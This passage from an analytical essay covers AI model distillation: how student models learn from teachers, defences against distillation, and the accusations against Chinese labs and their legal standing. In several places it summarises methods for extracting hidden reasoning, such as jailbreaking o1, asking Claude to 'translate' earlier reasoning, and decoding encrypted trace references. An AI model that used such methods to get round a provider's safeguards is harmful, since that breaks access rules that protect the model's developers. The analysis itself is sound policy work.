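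The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several attempts, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and the scores become the rewards in reinforcement learning. A mark out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, far less than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. Grading by the teacher is most useful for work that a program cannot check, such as an essay.

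The last use is to have the teacher write practice tasks, such as programming problems with tests that a solution must pass. The student then learns by trial and error and may never see a solution from the teacher, so hiding the teacher's reasoning doesn't prevent this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese companies using Claude in all four ways, including attempts to generate tens of thousands of tasks.

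### How much a student can learn

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers trained open models from Alibaba and Meta on the roughly 800,000 samples they had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. On the 2024 mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 per cent, about three times GPT-4o's score.

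For a direct comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's outputs. It reached only 47 per cent. At this size, training on a stronger model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning and took less computing power. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

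Far fewer samples can be enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from a pool of 59,000. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on these questions, each paired with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips and raised the model's score in the same competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples raised it only to 16, while training on 1,000 chosen at random raised it to 11.

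The test had only thirty problems. The most likely reason so little text had such a large effect is that the base model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the traces mainly taught it to work through problems at length and check its work. If so, a thousand traces would do much less for a weak base model, or in a field that the base model's training text hardly covered.

Newer experiments have tried to separate the value of a model's reasoning from the value of its answers. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that operate websites. Anthropic tested student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's programming work. Xu Chao summarises the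 results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report.

| Study | Test | No reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game* | School arithmetic problems | 3.4% | Not listed | 52 to 55% |
| *The Distillation Game* | Competition mathematics | 11.3% | Not listed | 12 to 16% |
| *Structured Distillation* | Tasks on websites | 33.6% | 27 to 31% (cut off partway) | 41.5% |
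| Anthropic | Repairing software | Not listed | 71.8% (summary) | 80.4% |

The gain on school arithmetic looks very large, but the model scored only 0.8 per cent before training, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On the harder problems the traces added at most five points, perhaps because the model was too small to follow them. In the website experiment, traces cut off after 250 or 500 characters gave worse results than using no traces. The researchers suspect that the student model learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

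### Where students fall short

A student model can nearly match its teacher on the tasks it trained on and still get worse at others. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes distilling a Qwen model with 32 billion weights into one with 8 billion. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student reached 99.3 per cent of the teacher's score on the trained tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, its score fell 3.7 per cent below what it had been before distillation, although the teacher was generally good at them.

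*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in four students that handle images as well as text. Distillation raised scores by 0.6 to 0.9 points on tests close to the training material and lowered them by 0.3 to 2.5 points on tests further away. The smallest student lost the most. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which puts the teacher's help in the student's prompts instead of making the student imitate the teacher. That method improved scores on both sets of tests, so the losses may come from imitation rather than from having a teacher.

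Distillation does not always cause these losses. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining and found that a teacher with only 0.7 billion weights made its student slightly worse at predicting familiar text but better at predicting unfamiliar text. Pretraining covers a huge variety of text, whereas the other experiments used narrower material. A competitor that copies only a model's programming skill should therefore expect uneven abilities, while one that collects a broad range of exchanges with the model may avoid this.

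A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In the experiments for *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights did worse under ordinary on-policy distillation with a 14-billion-weight teacher than with a 4-billion-weight one. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared two Gemma teachers on five tasks and found this effect on only one. On the other four, the larger teacher was as good or better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes how to test whether a trace suits a student by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. A company could use such a test to discard traces that its model cannot follow.

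A leading Chinese company would be training a model hundreds of times larger than most of these students, so the mismatch with an American teacher would probably be smaller. On-policy distillation, though, requires the teacher's probabilities. Researchers can get these from an open-weight model, but customers of Claude or ChatGPT normally can't.

### Is 16 million exchanges a lot?

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to pretrain V3. The exchanges are negligible as a source of general knowledge, but they are a very large dataset for improving a finished base model, with 20 times as many samples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

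The exchanges may be longer than assumed, because a model working as an agent can read long files at every step. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 320 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of V3's pretraining text, although the customer would have sent much of that text.

Distillation on this scale takes little money or compute. At $15 per million, the 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, less than a tenth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3's final training run. Training a model of V3's size once on those tokens would take about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3.

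Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, claims that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. By the sums above, training on the copied text needs few of them. Making the base model and running reinforcement learning afterwards take a lot of compute, so chip controls limit distillation mainly by restricting those two steps.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the results with 1,000 traces support this finding. The number of exchanges is still a poor measure of the benefit, which depends on how well the buyer chooses them, how good its base model is, and how much it could have learned without Claude.

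### How distillation differs from theft

| | Stolen weights | Stolen algorithmic secrets | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the competitor gets | The complete model | Methods for making models | Some of the model's abilities, in a different model |
| What it learns about the recipe | Part of it, by studying the file | The stolen part | Very little |
| What it must supply | Chips to run the model | Compute, data and engineers | A good base model, compute for training, and continued access to the teacher |
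| Quality of the first result | Equal to the original | Depends on the competitor's own resources | Often close on copied tasks, less reliable elsewhere |
| Value once the lab has a better model | Falls quickly | Lasts until other methods replace it | Falls quickly, unless the competitor repeats the process |
| Can it reach an unreleased model? | Yes | Yes, for the methods behind it | Only if someone gains access to the model |

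Distillation passes on abilities but not most of the methods used to build the original model. A student model trained on Claude's programming work contains no record of how Anthropic chose its data, designed the network or kept a large training run stable. Traces do give some hints. They can show that a model checks its answers or tries several approaches, and a skilled researcher may guess from this what the lab rewarded in training. But a company that wants to pretrain a better base model will learn little from a competitor's answers.

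Distillation can partly substitute for knowing an algorithmic secret. Suppose a lab discovers how to train an agent by reinforcement learning and uses the discovery to build one. A follower that copies the agent's behaviour gets part of the benefit without making the discovery, so guarding the secret does less to preserve the lab's lead.

### Keeping up and getting ahead

A company that depends on distillation can't start until it has access to the teacher. If it needs one month to collect exchanges and two more to train, test and release its own model, that model will come out at least three months after the teacher. Its lag behind the lab also includes any time the lab used the teacher privately before releasing it. If the company has to repeat this process for each new generation, it can keep the gap steady but can't close it by copying alone. A lab can widen the gap by holding back its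 best models. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the general public.

The mathematics of imitation points to the same limit. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect imitator would repeat the teacher's errors too. A competitor can get past this limit by training only on the teacher's correct solutions, which are better than the work the teacher usually produces. If a teacher solves a type of problem in 40 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, eight attempts will include at least one correct solution 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.98). Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, which lowers the figure, and the method works only where answers can be checked.

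The competitor can also distill from several teachers, or start with distillation and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Training on copied traces can help the student succeed in some attempts at problems it always failed before. Reinforcement learning can then improve it further, possibly beyond the teacher.

Distillation could help put a company ahead only if the company also had the compute and skill to do the remaining work. The original lab would also be running reinforcement learning, usually with more compute and without waiting for anyone else's release. To overtake it, a follower would need better methods of its own or an unusually strong base model, and distillation doesn't provide either. Distillation is most valuable to a company that is already good at training models and wants to avoid spending its limited compute on rediscovering what competitors' models can do.

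### Hiding the reasoning

Labs protect reasoning traces more closely than answers, usually by showing customers a summary or nothing. In Anthropic's test, student models trained on summaries still scored 71.8 per cent, so summaries reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, stresses the importance of exact traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries in programming and defensive security, even after a little reinforcement learning.

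Customers can sometimes extract a model's hidden reasoning traces. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the trace remains part of the conversation, and a customer can try to make the model repeat it. Some asked Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into other languages. Anthropic reports that one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

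OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by restricting changes to earlier parts of a conversation. If someone edits a previous message, OpenAI's system now drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also checks whether a model is putting its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract earlier reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker choosing techniques at random would now need about 500 attempts for each success instead of two. But an attacker who finds one reliable technique can keep using it until the company notices, so the average may overstate the protection.

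### Spotting linked accounts and altering outputs

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work. The pattern becomes visible only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts focused on one ability. Labs therefore look for shared payment methods, matching schedules and repeated wording, and they exchange technical clues with other labs and cloud companies. Sellers of access adapt. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers also save and sell their customers' conversations, so the buyer never has to send the teacher model a suspicious prompt.

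Another defence is to change the outputs so that they remain useful to people but harm a student model trained on them. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) adjusted teachers in this way using only mathematics problems. On a set of common-sense questions, an adjusted Qwen teacher scored 83 per cent, while a student trained on its outputs scored 6.5 per cent. Guessing would score about 20 per cent, because each question has five options. A competitor would quickly notice such a collapse and discard the data, but it would still have wasted money.

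In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences of this kind looked effective at first but failed after reinforcement learning. They point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, whereas a real competitor would go on training. They also found that simple attacks using text that customers can easily get from current services improved reasoning as much as more sophisticated ones that extracted the full hidden traces. That conflicts with OpenAI's finding that exact traces kept their advantage after light reinforcement learning. The amount of later training may explain the difference, but OpenAI also has an interest in showing that the traces it hides are valuable.

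### What honest users pay

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts legitimate users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent is doing complicated work, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. If the reasoning is hidden, users may take longer to stop an agent that is doing something destructive.

Automatic blocking also stops some innocent requests. Anthropic says the classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning have a false alarm rate of under 0.1 per cent. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, a 0.1 per cent rate would mean 100,000 wrongly blocked. Since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers can be charged for requests that Claude never answered. Some developers have also had to rewrite their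 software because new accounts can no longer edit earlier context in the newest models.

Blocking distillers costs the lab money too, because they are paying customers. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens and acknowledged that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. A lab also gains little by blocking distillers if they can switch to a competitor's model that is nearly as good.

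### Anthropic's figures for October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by an estimated 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic had also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

These are Anthropic's own estimates, and they can include only the extraction it detects. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the company also acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all of the new protections, and that it does not know how long the improvement will last.

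A large cut in data may also reduce the benefit to competitors by a much smaller proportion. If the same reduction applied to 16 million exchanges, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain, and the lower figure is 160 times the number of traces in the s1 experiment. Competitors can also keep collecting answers and summaries. Javaheri and colleagues think competitors could use these to reconstruct approximate reasoning, and suggest that defences could work better if they examined whole batches of requests instead of protecting one reply at a time.

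## The distillation accusations against Chinese labs

Between January 2025 and November 2026, American companies and government bodies accused at least eight Chinese companies of distilling American models. The first complaint concerned one company and came with little published evidence. The latest complaints give counts of exchanges, describe the software involved and name the models that supplied the training data. Together, the complaints make a strong case that large-scale copying happened. It is much less clear how good Chinese models would have been without it.

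### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek after the release of R1 of jailbreaking o1 (wording prompts so that a model breaks its own rules) to collect the reasoning that OpenAI hid from customers. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. The privacy group EPIC said Sacks might be right, but warned that everyone involved had reasons to portray DeepSeek's success as a violation, whether or not it was one.

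If DeepSeek's published account of R1 is right, stolen traces could have contributed little to the model's mathematical skill, though they could have helped with the later stages of its training.

OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House select committee on competition with the CCP. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters. OpenAI described its evidence more cautiously, saying it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation through new, disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, went much further, saying Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" (Taipei Times, 2026).

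### Anthropic's figures from February

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that similar metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

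In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted them to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's total.

### The White House memorandum

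On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies, but TechRadar reported that the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

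Kratsios was more cautious about the results than many who have cited him. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but he thought they let foreign companies release products that appear comparable at a fraction of the cost. The memorandum came out about three weeks before President Trump's trip to Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted, so it also had a diplomatic use.

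Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign than the three February ones combined. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports the alleged total as 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

### Seven companies and 190 million exchanges

In September Anthropic published a much fuller account covering seven companies. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days in each period, which assumes the activity lasted the whole period.

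| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the replies |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers |
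| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracted reasoning traces and used Claude to clean them |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ran a resale service through a shell company |

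Part of the accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek is that they passed off Claude's answers as those of their own models. Customers who thought they were using Kimi sometimes received answers from Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly identified people using its models inside certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus.

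Both companies also got round Anthropic's main protection for reasoning traces, which is that Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. By Anthropic's account, the companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full traces.

Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, extended the trial, and sent its users' sessions to Claude as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to gather material for distillation, though a company launching a model has ordinary reasons to offer a free trial.

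Alibaba seems to have sped up after Anthropic first accused it. If the count of 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June was complete, at least 122 million more came in the next eight weeks, or 2.2 million a day compared with 640,000 before. But Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba later. Either way, bans had a limited effect, because when Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

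### The joint advisory

The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on Chinese distillation of American models. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies accuse the sixth, StepFun, of using Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' work and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

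The advisory contains at least one mistake about DeepSeek. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out too late to have been used for either. They include Grok 4, from July 2025, GPT-5, from August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the end of September.

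The agencies most likely merged evidence from more than a year of activity into one sentence. They may instead have meant later versions of V3 and R1, both of which DeepSeek updated during 2025. That would explain some of the list, but the passage does not mention updates, and the same section describes R1 as "released in early 2025". Later versions also cannot explain Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied it. The evidence of copying may still be sound, but the passage cannot support the claim that copying produced the original R1.

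Other entries also suggest carelessness. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been of little use to the developers of Kimi K2. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without a false account.

The advisory calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That cost was probably small. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 37 billion tokens to add 10% to the figure. At the same price, its 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count would have cost around $45,000, assuming 20,000 tokens each. The figure also leaves out earlier research and hardware, which cost more than the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI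 Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no cost accounting of their own.

The agencies also claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report only weakly supports this. It mentions one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model without identifying it, and it describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus. The only company it describes as trying to distill Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

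### What the government knew in Beijing

The agencies' phrase is "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory. The agencies may have classified evidence, but on the public record their statement is an inference.

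Anthropic's report gives a reason to doubt that the Chinese government knew the details. Moonshot forwarded some requests from a user whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military. The user had uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded the full specifications of another Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. Officials would presumably have stopped the labs from sending such material to an American company if they had known about it. They could still have known that the labs were training on American models' answers, which was hardly a secret by 2026.

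### Can anyone check the attributions?

The American labs hold almost all of the evidence connecting accounts to companies and have published very little of it. Anthropic says it made these connections using IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other companies sometimes confirmed its findings. Outsiders cannot repeat that work without the logs.

Heavy use of a suspicious account does not prove that a lab is behind it. At its peak, Alibaba's operation allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. But a reseller that shares each account among many customers would produce the same pattern. People in China cannot buy American AI services openly, and Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the resellers' customers. The resellers make fake identity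 documents, and some agents travel to poorer countries to recruit people for in-person identity checks. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba used.

The requests themselves are better evidence. A hobbyist has no reason to attach the same hidden instruction to millions of prompts, or to feed Claude another company's customer conversations. If Anthropic has described these requests accurately, they are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic would also run a legal and commercial risk by inventing such detailed charges against large companies.

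Outsiders can test some of the charges. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so a researcher who saved replies from their paid services last summer could run the same prompts through the published models and check whether the style and abilities match. A business whose confidential data went to Claude could ask Anthropic for a copy. Neither test would show what the companies did with the replies.

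The accusations also come from fewer separate sources than their number suggests. According to SecureWorld, the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had published seven months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP in turn drew on the advisory for the joint report they published on 20 November. The report's third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool. These companies could explain why Americans use Chinese models, but not how Chinese labs train them. The committees also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings, and part of their report is classified.

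Still, the charges also come from others besides Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft saw activity on their own systems, and the agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic does not. It is very unlikely that all of them mistook ordinary customers for competitors.

### How much did copying help?

The number of exchanges is not enough to answer this question. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean traces it already had. DeepSeek and Moonshot used some of their exchanges to answer paying customers, and Anthropic does not know, or has not published, what share of them went into training.

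Lambert has tried to estimate the effect from his experience of building the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, together came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the dataset of worked examples for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a finished base model, but Lambert did not think it was crucial to the companies' abilities. Copied answers sometimes make a student model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a company to generate most of the text with its own model.

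Sokhansanj (2026) makes a related argument in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, observing that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but was among China's strongest developers. Anthropic's later figures weaken this point, because at its average July 2026 rate, DeepSeek would have matched its whole February total in just over four hours. They do not overturn it for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because that model was already available in April. But the February count covers only the traffic to Claude that Anthropic noticed.

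On the other side, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said distillation was clearly part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee in April that Chinese companies use it to make near-frontier models without costly innovation. This view has some support, since the companies kept paying for accounts, replacing banned ones and inventing ways to extract reasoning, which they would be unlikely to do if the answers were worthless. But the expense was modest, and a large company might spend that much for a small improvement. At 2,000 tokens of output per exchange and the Opus list price of $25 per million, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, and resellers charge less.

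Some of what the labs are buying may be ordinary data work rather than secret abilities. A writer at Interconnected met Chinese researchers who had tried local suppliers of training data and found their work too poor to use. American labs pay people to write examples and grade answers, and a Chinese lab without good suppliers can have Claude do both. Lambert adds that buying a model's answers also gives a lab computing power that export controls would otherwise deny it. On this account, distillation meaningfully lowers costs and speeds up development, but Chinese labs would gradually need it less if China's data industry improved.

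Training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results would measure the benefit of distillation directly. The Chinese companies could do this but have no reason to publish the results. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, study how much distillation adds. American labs have run such comparisons on smaller models, but nobody has published one for a Chinese model near the frontier.

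### How the accused have answered

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek's most relevant statement is still its denial in *Nature* that it deliberately trained V3's base model on other models' text, but Anthropic's 2026 accusations concern later work.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Both denials are general and do not address the replayed reasoning, the shell company or the forwarded requests.

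A more substantial defence is that distillation is common practice. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that distillation "is not inherently nefarious". Google distills its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models. But these examples cover only part of what Anthropic describes. Google owns the models it distills, and academics seldom use methods such as opening thousands of accounts with stolen cards.

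American labs are also accused of hypocrisy because they trained their models on text that other people wrote, often without asking. Sokhansanj argues that letting the labs learn from everyone while forbidding others to learn from them would concentrate power in a few companies. That is a good reason to be wary of giving the labs new property rights, but it does not excuse using a stolen key or sending a customer's private documents to another company without telling the customer.

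### Is it theft?

The companies almost certainly broke Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it forbids this use. But a breach of contract is not theft, and as Sokhansanj says, the word would have no limit if every breach of terms counted as theft. A lab would also have trouble enforcing an American judgment against a company in Beijing.

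Copyright is poorly suited to stopping distillation. It protects a model's source code, which a distiller never sees. American law does not treat an AI system as an author, so nobody owns the copyright to text that Claude writes without enough human contribution. Patents do not help either, because copying a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method.

Whether distillation violates trade secret law is a harder question. A model's ordinary answers are not secret, because any customer can obtain them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a company pursue a trade secret claim against a rival that had gathered huge numbers of its online insurance quotes, even though anyone could request a single quote. But that case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj concluded in July that distillers were very unlikely to be liable.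 That might change if they obtained a model's full, non-public reasoning, but Sokhansanj saw "no evidence that's happening" at the time.

Two months later Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done this. If Anthropic can prove that, it has a stronger claim than Sokhansanj allowed, because it had encrypted the traces and the companies got around the encryption. It would still have to persuade a court that reasoning written in response to someone else's question is Anthropic's secret, and that the traces had commercial value because they were hidden. Student models learn more from full traces than from summaries, which would help Anthropic prove the second point.

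Even a proven trade secret theft would not automatically be economic espionage. As in Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors would have to show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The advisory claims that Beijing probably knew about the distillers, but that does not establish what the distillers themselves knew or intended.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, looks more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held, in effect, that people do not break it merely by using their access for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is therefore probably safe. But in *United States v. Cuomo* another court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get protected records from a public website. Someone who uses a stolen key, or opens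 a false account after a ban, is closer to *Cuomo*. Prosecutors would then need to connect the fraud to the lab. If an independent reseller stole the keys and the lab only bought access, the lab could say it did not know, although MiniMax would find that hard to argue if it really owned the reseller.

"Theft" is accurate for some of the methods, such as using stolen cards and keys, and may prove accurate for obtaining hidden reasoning. It is a metaphor when applied to training on ordinary answers.

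### What Washington has done about it

In NSTM-4, the government promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Lawfare's commentators called this "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese labs. Alibaba's campaign, which had begun the day before, supports that doubt.

The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them. The bill could avoid the argument over trade secrets,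 on which existing sanctions law depends. In November the two House committees were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". The October sanctions on companies linked to Ding concerned copied files, so they do not set a precedent for punishing a company that trained on a model's answers.

AI labs that share information about customers may break antitrust law, because they are competitors. Sokhansanj favours an explicit exemption. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. SecureWorld adds that the advisory calls for labs, cloud companies and resellers to share information but doesn't name anyone to organise it.

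The agencies also advise labs to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, without telling them. They recommend that labs tell legitimate safety researchers about any such change. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A large business and a distiller can look alike, since both may send millions of similar requests.

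### A channel that security does not close

Aschenbrenner's chapter on security did not discuss distillation, which is now the best-documented way that American AI abilities reach China. His remedies would do little to stop it, because distillers use the outputs of models that the labs sell access to. Even if the accusations are true, they would not confirm his prediction that secret methods would leak from the labs. They would suggest that Chinese companies had another way to stay close to the American labs, which would weaken his claim that leaks were the most likely way.

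The accusations also count against the most extreme claims about espionage. A company that had Claude's weights could run the model on its own chips, read all of its reasoning and produce as many examples as it liked. It would not need thousands of false accounts, or 12,000 experiments to find a prompt that revealed hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek would not have had to send its customers' requests to San Francisco. A Chinese intelligence agency might hold stolen weights and refuse to share them, or a company might lack the chips to run them at scale. But if the Harrises were right that China had the labs' secrets and was passing them to its leading companies, those companies should have been able to match Claude without going to such trouble to buy its answers in the summer of 2026.

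## The costs of secrecy and the part of government

Aschenbrenner's sixth premise was that locking down the labs is worth the drawbacks and will eventually require government involvement. The most obvious drawback is slower research. Critics of secrecy think it would also weaken safety work, concentrate power and drive away some of the researchers who make the discoveries.

### Why a single lab spends too little

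Situational Awareness describes lab security as a tragedy of the commons. A lab that slows its research by a tenth to protect its secrets bears the whole setback itself, in a market where the best models of 2025 were only about four months apart. The whole country, including the lab's competitors, benefits when the lab keeps a secret from China.

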